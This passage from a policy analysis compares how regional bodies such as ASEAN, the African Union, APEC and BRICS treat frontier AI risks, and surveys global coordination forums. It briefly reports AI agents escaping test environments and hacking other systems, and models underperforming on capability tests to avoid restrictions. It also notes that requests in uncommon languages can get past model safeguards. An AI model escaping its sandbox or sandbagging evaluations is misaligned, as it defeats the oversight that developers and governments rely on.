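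The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest to the subject in its opening pages with a foreword by Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology. Vaishnaw ties AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and the readiness of institutions, and calls for fair access to computing power and data. His view is closer to the AU's than to that of the report's chapter on risks.

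Several of APEC's scores are generous. In Chengdu, the APEC ministers listed "ICT security" and "supply chain resilience" as subjects on which members should share good practice. Each earns a 1 because the danger is fairly obvious, although a supply chain can fail for reasons unrelated to foreign control. The leaders who adopted the AI Initiative wanted to help workers "navigate the AI transition" but did not mention possible job losses. Without these allowances, all nine of the APEC Initiative's scores would be zero.

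### What a zero can mean

Differences in length and purpose account for some of the zeros. The AU's strategy has more than sixty pages, while the Chengdu statement has eighteen short paragraphs, many of them about networks, skills and investment. A long strategy has room for nearly every risk any contributor raised. The AU was planning for a continent, ASEAN was advising officials on policy, and the APEC ministers were recording what they could agree on at a one-day meeting.

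The different purposes of the Chengdu and Bletchley meetings are enough to account for much of the contrast in scores. The APEC ministers had met to discuss the digital economy, while the Bletchley governments had met to discuss frontier AI, and their text covers cyberattacks, biotechnology and control. Length cannot explain the gap, because both texts are somewhat over a thousand words long, and governments negotiated both. The scores alone do not show how the APEC ministers would have answered a direct question about frontier risks.

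The BRICS summit in Rio is an even clearer example. On 6 July 2025 the leaders adopted BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), a general text about their cooperation. TASS's *Global AI governance must address needs of all nations* (2025) quotes its statement that AI governance "should mitigate potential risks". That sentence names no risk, so it would score 0 in every column. *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025) reports that the leaders issued a separate statement on AI that same evening. The separate statement lists several kinds of misuse, so anyone who scored only the sentence in the general declaration would wrongly conclude that the leaders had no particular misuse in mind.

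A score of 0 for loss of control can be misleading, because even a government that is plainly worried about it may commission a paper that leaves it out. The AU took its list of threats from the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, one of several annexes to *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit. Annex B covers cyberattacks, fraud, disinformation and instructions for weapons, but not loss of control. It looks only as far as 2025 and leaves out military risks, while another annex deals with the future risks of frontier AI. Scored by itself, Annex B would get a 0 for loss of control, although the British government commissioned it for a summit where control was one of the main subjects.

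Annex B also warns that organisations could come to rely too heavily on supply chains that are opaque, fragile and controlled by a few firms. The two frontier-safety texts in the table leave out this kind of concern. The warning is about critical infrastructure in general, not African sovereignty, but the problem could affect a tax office in Nairobi as well as a hospital in Leeds. The zeros for foreign suppliers therefore apply to those two texts, not to everything written by people concerned with frontier AI.

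Annex B, the British text that the AU used, warned that generative AI could help violent groups assemble knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It added that these groups would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, but that these barriers were falling. The AU's list includes none of this, so at first sight its drafters seem to have read the warning and rejected it.

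A closer comparison makes this less certain. The AU's list follows the three points on digital, political and physical risks in the British summary, which doesn't mention weapons either. The passage on weapons comes later, in a more detailed list, so a drafter who worked from the summary could have missed it.

But the drafters made their own additions to the summary's list. They added illegal surveillance and violence against women to the digital threats, and military systems to the physical ones, even though the British document had excluded military uses. They clearly thought about what Africa needed from the list, and they did not add knowledge about biological weapons. This is modest evidence that they considered that risk less urgent, though they may still have thought it real. It is not evidence of the views of the 55 governments whose ministers later approved the strategy.

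Bengio and colleagues also have zero counts for bias and privacy, but they state that their scope is narrower, which removes most of the doubt about the omissions. The BRICS leaders similarly limited their AI guidelines to non-military uses. If the APEC leaders had added a sentence assigning severe risks to another forum, their zero counts would be much easier to interpret.

### Who signed at Bletchley

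The signatures on the Bletchley Declaration are a more direct check on whether bodies that omit a risk are unconcerned about it. In November 2023 the signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, "either deliberate or unintentional". The list of countries that the UK Government published with the declaration includes twelve that are in Latin America or belong to ASEAN, the AU, BRICS, the SCO or the Arab League. Several of these groups overlap, and APEC adds rich countries such as Japan and the United States.

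The table sets the signatures beside the highest scores for weapons and loss of control in each grouping's main AI texts.

| Grouping | Members that joined the Bletchley Declaration | Share | Weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN | Indonesia, Philippines, Singapore | 3 of 11 | 2 | 2 |
| African Union | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | 3 of 55 | 0 | 0 |
| APEC | Australia, Canada, Chile, China, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea, United States | 11 of 21 | 0 | 0 |
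| BRICS | Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, United Arab Emirates | 5 of 10 | 0 | 0 |
| SCO | China, India | 2 of 10 | 0 | 1 at most |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Chile | 2 of 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Arab League | Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | 2 of 22 | 1 | 1 |

A body's share of Bletchley signatories does not predict its scores. APEC has the highest share but scores 0 for both misuse and loss of control, while the Arab League has one of the lowest and mentions both. Indonesia accepted the Bletchley warning and then joined in three very different regional texts: ASEAN's page on frontier risks, APEC's AI Initiative, and the BRICS statement, which contains nothing on weapons or loss of control.

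APEC provides the strongest evidence that leaving a risk out of a document does not prove a lack of concern about it. More than half of APEC's members, including the United States and China, had signed a warning about misuse and control two years before APEC's leaders adopted the AI Initiative, so their officials must have known about these risks. The Initiative omits them either because no member proposed including them or because at least one objected.

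The evidence from the AU is weaker. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed at Bletchley eight months before the union adopted its strategy, so three governments knew of the warning and accepted a text without it. But three of 55 members could not have decided the strategy's content, and the other 52 had made no such commitment. The signatures show that the strategy does not fully represent the views of those three members, but they are not evidence of what the others thought.

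A signature is also imperfect evidence of concern, because the declaration was not binding and required little of the governments that signed it. The US administration that signed in 2023 had left office before APEC's leaders met in Gyeongju, and its successor was openly hostile to international regulation of AI. For the United States, the omission from APEC's texts may well reflect a real change of view.

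The signatories also resolved to cooperate on frontier risks "through existing international fora and other relevant initiatives". On any ordinary reading, that includes APEC and ASEAN. ASEAN's members included a page on frontier risks in their guide, but the eleven APEC governments that made this promise have so far included nothing on control in the AI texts they adopted together in APEC. They may be keeping the promise elsewhere, for instance at the later AI summits or through the expert panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but it gave them a reason to raise the subject at APEC too.

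A missing signature does not show indifference either, because Britain convened the meeting and chose whom to invite. The UK government (2023) called the participants "leading AI nations" in its press release, and few African or South-East Asian countries would have been on such a list. Malaysia did not sign, yet two years later it was the main promoter of ASEAN's AI Safety Network.

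## Why do these texts say little about frontier risks, and is that reasonable?

Many governments whose regional texts omit frontier risks had already accepted a warning about them at Bletchley, so they probably didn't omit them out of ignorance. Researchers and commentators have proposed better explanations: most of these countries use frontier models without building them, their citizens suffer from harms that are easier to see, they have few regulators, outsiders influence their drafts, and some of the texts are old. Each explanation fits only some of the texts.

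### Using models that others build

*The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, an article in the online magazine Tech Policy Press, attributes 101 of the 109 most important machine learning models to the United States, Western Europe or China, and only two to a country in the Global South, Egypt. The count is a few years old, but the physical reasons for the imbalance change slowly. Africa has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data centre capacity, according to *From Divide to Delivery*, by the Washington research institute CSIS. Most of South Asia, South-East Asia and Latin America depends on infrastructure elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

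A government with no frontier developer under its laws can commit to fewer actions on frontier risks. British officials can ask a company in London to test a model before releasing it, but Ghana has no such company. Ghanaian officials can decide how their hospitals and schools use AI, and African policymakers tend to discuss uses like these. Tech Policy Press' *AGI vs AAI* describes a summit where they spoke repeatedly of "use cases" and "AI solutions" and announced a hub in Rwanda to bring practical tools to health care, farming and education.

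Richer countries also held the early discussions mostly among themselves. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written shortly before the Bletchley summit, names the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI as exclusive forums. It suggests that policymakers in developed countries might prefer them because small, similar groups agree faster and because, if only a few countries produce the most advanced AI, perhaps only those few need to coordinate. Officials who aren't invited have little occasion to work out a position on frontier risks. African officials still have few such occasions, since only one African country takes part in the international network of AI safety institutes, according to Iluobe and Selvan.

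This explanation fits the African Union and the Latin American ministers well, but not the groupings that include China, which builds frontier models. The texts adopted by APEC, BRICS and the SCO contain almost nothing on loss of control, and APEC also includes the United States. ASEAN, whose members mostly use models built elsewhere, has adopted the fullest passage on frontier risks of any of these bodies.

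### Harms that officials recognise

Officials do not need a theory of AI to see the damage from deepfakes, hate speech and cyberattacks. Segun and colleagues report that criminals in Ghana use deepfakes to impersonate people's relatives and ask for mobile money. During the war in Tigray, deepfakes and AI-generated hate speech worsened ethnic conflict in Ethiopia. Kenya recorded about 840 million "cyber threats" in the last three months of 2024, although a number that large probably consists mostly of unsuccessful automated probes.

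Iluobe and Selvan add that these harms have identifiable victims, create political pressure at home and fit existing rules on data, media and crime. Deepfakes also hurt politicians personally, which may make them more willing to pass a law. The harm from power concentrating in a few AI companies is more diffuse, and even a government that worries about it may not know what to put in a law.

Regional bodies also plan for harms that have barely appeared, so visibility cannot be the whole reason they say little about frontier risks. ASEAN, the African Union and the Latin American ministers all want to prepare workers for automation. Yet by late 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, national studies from Denmark and the United States had found no effect of AI on overall employment, though other studies found fewer jobs for young workers in exposed occupations. Ministries already deal with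 job losses, for example by organising training courses, as they already deal with scams. No minister has had to deal with a computer system that evades its operators.

Biological weapons have had their own treaty and specialists for decades, so unfamiliarity does not explain why the African Union is silent on AI help with them.

### Few regulators, large ambitions

Segun and colleagues note that many African states struggle to enforce their data protection laws. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) concede that poverty, armed conflict and weak institutions consume much of these countries' attention and money. Limited money and attention explain why a text proposes few actions, but not why it leaves out a risk altogether, since naming a risk takes only a sentence.

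One well-staffed member may be able to improve a text for everyone. Singapore has a national AI safety institute, and *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance*, a page on the website of its technology regulator, IMDA, credits the working group with leading the work on the Expanded Guide. Officials who follow frontier research could have raised it there. But Japan, South Korea and Canada also set up safety institutes after Bletchley, and all three belong to APEC, where the institutes made no visible difference.

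The fear of falling behind probably matters more than staff numbers. Iluobe and Selvan open their essay with a 2026 remark by Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed: "Our slumber worries me more than AI". Nigeria connects AI with its hope of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. Iluobe and Selvan call this the "catch-up imperative" and think it affects what governments believe needs governing. A minister who sees delay as the main danger will tend to see a safety test as more delay. But the African strategies they rated share this ambition and still differ widely in their attention to safety, so while ambition may lower that attention everywhere, something else must explain the differences.

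### Outside influence and old drafts

Iluobe and Selvan also attribute the neglect of safety partly to the influence of technology companies. They cite research by Khanal and colleagues showing that large firms influence which issues policymakers prioritise. ASEAN's Expanded Guide does contain passages that companies would like. It repeatedly balances disclosure against the protection of trade secrets, and one of its four detailed examples of good practice is an internal programme at the consulting firm Accenture.

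None of this shows that a company had a warning about frontier risks removed. The leading developers may not even have wanted that. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated their own plans for managing severe risks in 2025, so these companies may care more about keeping rules voluntary than about preventing discussion of the risks.

Donors have, if anything, encouraged attention to frontier risks. Canadian and British development money funded the African safety agenda by Segun and colleagues. The Canadian government has supported the institute that published the paper by Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, and the African Union took its list of safety threats from a British government document. If donors controlled African texts on AI, those texts would probably mention frontier risks more often.

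The age of a text matters too. ASEAN published its first guide in February 2024 and the African Union adopted its strategy that July, when AI agents could do little useful work alone. Bengio and colleagues report that by late 2025, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. It is reasonable that a text from 2024 missed this. Its age does not excuse leaving out weapons, however, since the British document of 2023 had already warned about them. Nor does age excuse the texts that APEC and the SCO adopted in the second half of 2026. A trade mandate and the need for every member's consent better explain why those texts say little than the state of the technology does.

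### Why present harms might deserve priority

None of these causes determines whether the regional emphasis is sensible, because a government can adopt a good policy for a bad reason, such as flattery from a technology company.

Suppose a telecommunications regulator in a poor country employs twelve people who understand AI. If it assigned them to scams that use cloned voices, they could make phone companies block numbers and persuade banks to delay suspicious transfers, which might protect people's savings within a year. They could instead study whether future models will evade their developers, but they would mostly read the work of better-equipped teams abroad and would have no authority over the developers. Someone who believes frontier risks are serious could still think these twelve people should work on scams.

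Low adoption strengthens this argument for some risks. More than half of working-age adults in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use AI, but Bengio and colleagues think the rate is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A country where few offices use AI has more time before people forget how to work without it. But low adoption does not protect it from fraudsters or hackers using AI in other countries.

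There is also a political argument that frontier safety mainly reflects the concerns of the countries that build the models. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) frames this as "securitization", the international relations term for presenting an issue as a threat to survival to justify extraordinary measures, which here include American export controls on advanced chips. On this account, institutions in rich countries define safety through existential risk and keeping up at the frontier, while people in poorer countries experience AI as heavier policing, biometric systems that exclude them from services, and imported tools for suppressing dissent.

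The argument is stronger on export controls than on compute thresholds, rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. *The LLM Mirage* describes such thresholds as a barrier to local innovation, but a threshold meant for systems that cost hundreds of millions of dollars would hardly affect a far cheaper project like Thailand's national language model. An export control that bans the sale of a chip to a country is a barrier to every developer there.

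The source of a concern is also weak evidence of whether it is correct. Companies that build frontier models might exaggerate the dangers to make their products sound powerful, or play them down to avoid regulation. Segun and colleagues make the complaint more carefully. They fear that as influential states concentrate on technical safety, worldwide rules will leave out the social and economic effects of AI, to which regions like Africa are more vulnerable.

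### Is safety a luxury for poor states?

The bluntest defence of the regional emphasis is that AI safety is a luxury, which a state can address once it has met more basic needs. Iluobe and Selvan quote the businessman Tony Elumelu as saying that Africa should not even talk about AI while it lacks electricity. They accept that governments short of clinics and power stations have good reason to put uncertain or distant risks aside, but they think the argument is incomplete and offer two replies.

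The main AI risks for Africa, they say, are disinformation, abusive surveillance and lost jobs, which have already arrived, and dependence on foreign technology, which is growing. Delay in addressing these risks would therefore cause harm.

That argument works well against postponing all work on safety, but less well against the regional bodies, which already give disinformation and scams a good deal of attention and postpone only the frontier risks. Someone could accept the whole argument and still leave loss of control until later.

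Iluobe and Selvan also reply that the choice between safety and growth is not fixed. They argue that optimistic talk hides the constraints and that companies that profit from adoption help to set the agenda. They eventually call the trade-off "largely artificial", which goes too far, because a ministry with one AI specialist has to choose what that person works on. But a government that can pay for an AI hub and a yearly conference could spend some of that money on checking what it buys.

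A stronger reply than either would start from what each precaution costs. A bus company in a poor country has less money for brakes than one in a rich country, but its passengers are also further from a good hospital, so it should probably buy the brakes and skip the expensive collision radar. Precautions against AI also vary in cost. An institute that can inspect the inside of frontier models is expensive, while naming a risk in a strategy or asking a supplier for its test results is nearly free. The luxury argument is therefore a decent reason to leave the institute to others, but not to leave frontier risks out of a strategy.

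*The Global South can't afford to sit out the AI debate*, an article in the Rwandan newspaper The New Times, gives a simpler reason not to wait. AI tools already influence decisions about education, health care and finance across the Global South, so a country that postpones the debate still gets the technology.

### Who would suffer most

Abungu and colleagues make the fullest case that poorer countries should worry about frontier AI. They use "highly capable AI" to mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and in 2024 they expected such systems within five to ten years. They argue that these systems would do disproportionate harm in countries with weak state institutions, frequent armed conflict, high trust in technology and exports that depend on cheap labour. They describe six ways this could happen, and regional texts already deal with most of them in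 some form.

| Harm that Abungu and colleagues expect | Nearest concern in the regional texts |
|---|---|
| A much harsher economy | Job losses (ASEAN, African Union, Latin American ministers), the "AI divide" (African Union) |
| More damaging armed conflict | Autonomous weapons and misread crises (African Union) |
| Repressive and lasting authoritarian rule | "Unlawful" surveillance (African Union) |
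| Manipulation on a new scale | Disinformation (nearly all) |
| Deeper cultural subordination | Threats to languages and values (African Union, Arab League) |
| Catastrophe from AI that does not act on human values | ASEAN's page on frontier risks, one general fear in the Arab League's charter |

The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks. Only the last row, on misalignment, covers a risk that is largely absent from the regional texts. In the other rows, Abungu and colleagues mainly say that familiar harms could become much worse, and that a general concern about AI will not be enough to deal with them.

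Their account of jobs shows why the difference in scale matters. Many developing countries earn money from call centres and other online work that foreign companies have moved there because wages are low. If AI becomes cheaper than those workers, the companies could bring the work back and automate it. The country would lose an export industry even if none of its own firms bought an AI system. Bengio and colleagues mention the same possibility. The training courses that regional bodies propose would help workers whose jobs change, but would be much less help to a city whose main employer has left.

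The claim that such countries have the least protection is plausible, and Myanmar is a precedent. When it reopened to the world in 2011, less than 1% of its people had internet access, and by 2020 about 44% did. The internet brought information and business, but people also used online platforms to spread hate speech, which made ethnic violence worse. Abungu and colleagues use the case to show how quickly a foreign invention can transform a society that has had no time to prepare.

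Language adds a weakness specific to AI. Bengio and colleagues report that people can sometimes get around a model's safeguards by writing in a language that is uncommon in its training data. A model might therefore refuse a dangerous request in English but answer the same request in Khmer or Amharic. Government computer systems are often weak too. Segun and colleagues warned in 2025 that AI programming tools could help people find and exploit holes in poorly protected government websites.

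Severe harms, such as those from a computer worm or a new pathogen, also spread beyond the country whose company trained the model. The best argument for leaving the few countries that build frontier AI to manage these risks is that everyone else would benefit if they coordinated well. But this depends on those countries getting along and on the models staying with their developers, and anyone can download an open-weight model.

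Phar and Li (2026), commentators in South-East Asia, make a similar point about the American and Chinese governments in *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own*. They argue that a hotline between Washington and Beijing would help the superpowers manage crises between them but would not spare the region the "collateral damage of frontier tech".

### Rules that are hard to change later

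Iluobe and Selvan warn that governments are now choosing infrastructure, standards and partners for AI, and that these choices are hard to reverse. A few countries are writing most of the standards. According to work by Ireri and colleagues, which Iluobe and Selvan cite, safety tests from rich countries do not transfer reliably to African conditions. A government that adopts a foreign standard could therefore certify systems that fail its own citizens. Iluobe and Selvan call this "governance dependency".

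Countries that don't build frontier AI may have more influence over its risks than they think. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that some Global South countries can affect how the world governs catastrophic risks from AI.

The difficulty of changing rules is also a reason to be cautious about adopting them. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Zhao (2026), in *Donald Trump and Xi Jinping should align on AI*, resolves the dilemma by arguing that preparation has to come before certainty when the possible outcomes are systemic and irreversible. That is sensible, but a bad rule can be hard to reverse too. The worry about lock-in is therefore a better reason to help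 write the standards than to adopt strict ones quickly.

### What happened in 2026

In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly bought access to other models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first sixteen days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that many of these breaches are thought to involve AI.

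The rise weakens the case for ASEAN's way of sorting risks by time. In January 2025, its guide listed AI help with "effective cyber-attacks" as a risk for future consideration. Bengio and colleagues report that by the end of that year, criminals and groups associated with states were already using AI in their operations, and an AI agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition.

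It also weakens the idea that only the builders of frontier models need to act. Attackers who use a cheap open model do not need a leading company's cooperation, and an agreement among a handful of governments would not take the model away from them.

The British agency, however, found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not otherwise new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This supports the regional bodies' approach, because most of them put cybersecurity, training and shared warnings near the centre of their plans. Installing software updates promptly protects an energy company in Vietnam better than a government statement on frontier AI does. But good practice requires staff, and the countries with the fewest staff will be the slowest to install updates.

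Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed failures of control, in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

### Does ASEAN's statement still hold?

ASEAN wrote in a January 2025 guide that there was a broad consensus that current technology could not escape human control. That consensus was about the technology of almost two years ago. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. If that pace merely continued, agents in December 2026 could handle tasks about ten times as long as they could when ministers approved the guide.

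Taken literally, the statement is probably still true. ASEAN was writing about AI that becomes "fully autonomous and independent of human constraint", and an agent that leaves a test environment does not fit that description if its developer can still shut it down. The agent also doesn't need a hidden purpose to do this, since an agent told to solve a problem may break into another computer because the answer is stored there.

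As advice to officials, though, the statement is out of date. When Bengio and colleagues finished collecting evidence in late 2025, the clearest examples of AI systems undermining oversight came from laboratory experiments, and the systems usually failed in basic ways or got caught. The disclosures of 2026 concern agents that affected systems outside the test. These incidents are far from catastrophic, but they are early signs that should lead ASEAN to revisit the page.

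The consensus also rested partly on tests, which have become less reliable. Models now often detect that they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower on capability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. A reassuring result is therefore weaker evidence than it was when ASEAN wrote its guide. If the ministers kept the sentence in a new edition, they would need to say who agrees with it, which systems it covers and what evidence supports it.

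### What is reasonable on misuse

The evidence on misuse is direct enough to judge the regional texts fairly firmly. They were right to emphasize scams, fakes and ordinary cybersecurity, because large numbers of people are being harmed in these areas. APEC should have been less vague about the misuse of AI. Attacks that close ports and banks disrupt trade, so the subject falls within a trade forum's mandate.

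Biological and chemical weapons are a harder case because there is no known series of attacks like those on computer systems. The evidence comes mostly from developers' own tests, and Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to judge how much the need for materials still holds novices back. A regional body could reasonably decide to spend little on these risks, but saying nothing about them is less reasonable, because one successful attack could kill many people and naming an office to receive warnings takes little effort. Some of the preparation is useful anyway, since a laboratory that can identify an engineered pathogen can also identify the cause of an ordinary outbreak.

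### What is reasonable on loss of control

It is not possible to reach as firm a verdict on loss of control, because experts still disagree about whether it is plausible and when it might happen, and one year of incidents has not settled that. It would be wrong to criticise the African Union or the Latin American ministers for not treating it as an established danger.

A country that uses frontier models but doesn't build them has almost no influence over what they can do or how they tend to behave, but it has a great deal of influence over where people deploy them. Its own officials decide whether an AI agent may connect to the power grid or the central bank, what else it can reach from there, and which actions it may take without human approval. Bengio and colleagues count all of these among the conditions that affect how likely a loss of control is and how severe it would be. Contrary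 to a common view, then, these countries can do more than wait for developers to solve the problem.

Suppose the national electricity company in Laos buys an AI agent to predict demand. The energy ministry could let it read grid data but give it no way to switch anything off, and could require engineers to practise running the grid without it. The ministry would lose some of the savings that a more independent agent might bring, which matters in a poor country. But it could take these precautions without a safety institute or a view on whether AI will one day escape human control. They would also limit the damage if a hacker took over the agent or if it got the forecast wrong.

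## What do the differences mean for global coordination?

Governments need to share information about how AI agents misbehave, and to roughly agree on what to share. An energy ministry in Laos can decide what an AI agent may switch off, but it cannot find out alone if the same agent misbehaved at a power company in Ghana last month. By late 2026, governments had half a dozen forums for sharing this information, but most of the governments behind the regional texts belonged only to the largest ones, which have the least power.

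### Who sits where

The most technical forum is a network of government bodies that test AI models, launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only African founder and Singapore the only one from ASEAN. No Latin American or Arab government was a founder, nor was China or India. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, credits the United States with promoting the network and working with other countries on joint tests of frontier models. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped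 "safety" from their own names.

The summits that began at Bletchley Park are much broader. Governments met again in Seoul in 2024, in Paris in 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026, the first summit hosted by a developing country. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the Paris declaration. In New Delhi, the United States, China and dozens of other countries signed a declaration calling for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, a phrase that would fit in a statement by APEC's leaders. More governments have signed as the declarations have moved away from the severe risks named at Bletchley.

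The United Nations (UN) General Assembly decided in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Forty experts sit on the panel in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Every UN member may take part in the Global Dialogue, so Malawi and Bolivia have the same right to speak there as the United States and China. Neither body can oblige a government or a company to do anything.

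China has founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea to APEC's leaders in 2025, saying the organization could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", Dawn reported. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. About a third of the first signatories were African, compared with one in ten of the testing network's founders. Indonesia and Laos also signed, as Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports, so ASEAN has members in both groups.

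By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China would now work to get the organisation running, focusing on practical cooperation and training for the Global South. The RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making AI systems work together and supporting open-source development. These are much closer to what the African Union and BRICS have asked for than joint tests of frontier models are. The agreement's aims include "safe" AI, but none of the listed functions is to check whether a model is dangerous.

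| Forum | Who takes part | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Ten founding members, mostly rich | Shared ways of testing models |
| AI summits | Dozens of governments, with companies and researchers | Non-binding declarations |
| UN scientific panel | Forty experts | Scientific assessments |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members | Discussion |
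| WAICO | 38 founding members | Technical standards, training |
| US–China dialogue and alert channel | Two governments | Warnings, exchange of testing practice |

Including more countries in AI rule-making would solve only part of the problem. Okolo and Raji argue that the OECD's principles and the European Union's AI Act are gaining worldwide influence although most Global Majority countries had no part in writing them. They also describe why these countries would struggle to participate effectively even if they were included. About 37% of Africans use the internet, compared with 67% of people worldwide. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top-tier AI talent migrates abroad. A small country's delegation may therefore have a vote but nobody who can judge a technical report on a frontier model.

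WAICO promises training to address this gap, which is reason enough for many governments to join. But the training may not change who writes the standards. Okolo and Raji name China's Baidu alongside Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies whose choices become standards for everyone else. WAICO, which China proposed, hosts and leads, could easily give its members better access to Chinese systems without giving them much say over how Chinese companies build them.

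### What Washington will accept

At the APEC summit on 19 November 2026, US President Donald Trump opposed "globalist" regulation of AI and called the technology almost completely good, with some bad elements that required careful management, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). Chinese President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control at the same summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

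The United States evidently objects to rules that an international body would write and that might slow American companies in their race with Chinese ones, not to testing or human control as such. Nine days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in a speech that the United States expected to exchange best practices with China on testing advanced models before their release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

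The United States also coordinates readily on security when security means supply chains. On 15 November, Australia, Japan, Israel, the United Kingdom and others signed a US-led declaration promising to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from undue influence. The Queenslander's *PM spruiks AI standards as world looks to US and China* (2026) explains that China dominates these supply chains. BRICS leaders have much the same worry, which they call "digital sovereignty", but they fear dependence on different countries.

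This stance limits each forum in a different way. In forums where texts need American consent, such as APEC, governments can agree on how to test a model but not on a rule to keep a failing model off the market. A General Assembly majority can outvote the United States, but the Assembly's resolutions on AI are not binding. WAICO's members can agree without the United States, but an American developer could ignore their standards unless it wanted to sell in their countries.

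That last condition matters because a government can regulate its own market without an international agreement. Australia plans to introduce a law in early 2027 that would require AI companies to allow independent evaluations of their models and maintain security controls throughout development. In Manila, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese offered ASEAN a digital partnership that includes work on AI safety standards, though The Queenslander found that the offer gave little detail about money and methods. A requirement shared by eleven South-East Asian countries would be harder for a developer to ignore than one from Laos alone, but ASEAN has shown no sign of wanting a common requirement.

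### The alert channel between the US and China

The United States and China have gone further with each other than either has in a larger forum. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that on 20 September 2026 in Manhattan, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and kept chip export controls out of the talks. Roytburg (2026) describes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* how the two countries held their first AI dialogue that week, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. By 26 September both governments had announced the channel.

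The United States and China announced their dialogue under different names. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote of an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both and explains that Trump coined the American term because he dislikes "AI". Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability. A reader who took the American text literally would conclude that the channel covers only machines that may not exist yet.

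The quarrel over names also suggests a simpler reason why "AI" disappeared from the texts that APEC's leaders adopted in Shenzhen. If Washington wanted "super intelligence" and Beijing wanted "AI", both could have accepted "digital and emerging technologies". The timing fits. APEC's ministers wrote freely about AI in Chengdu in July, the White House was using its own term by September, and the leaders met in November. No public document confirms this explanation, but it requires less guesswork than a hidden dispute about safety.

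Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The meeting did not obviously settle these questions. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on guardrails but describes none of them. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting contains no specific safety mechanism.

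Bessent was more definite about military AI, but he gave two versions of the agreement in one interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said the leaders agreed that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being. The first version would not let a drone choose any target by itself, while the second would let it choose hundreds if a general had ordered the attack. The African Union's Peace and Security Council, which wants meaningful human control over weapons, would need the first version.

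### Five possible agreements

The regional texts support some agreements far better than others. The table starts with the agreement that has the most support.

| Possible agreement | Best support in the regional texts | Missing piece |
|---|---|---|
| Action on scams and deepfakes | ASEAN's Expanded Guide, the African Union's strategy, APEC's Chengdu statement | Duties for banks, phone companies and platforms that apply across borders |
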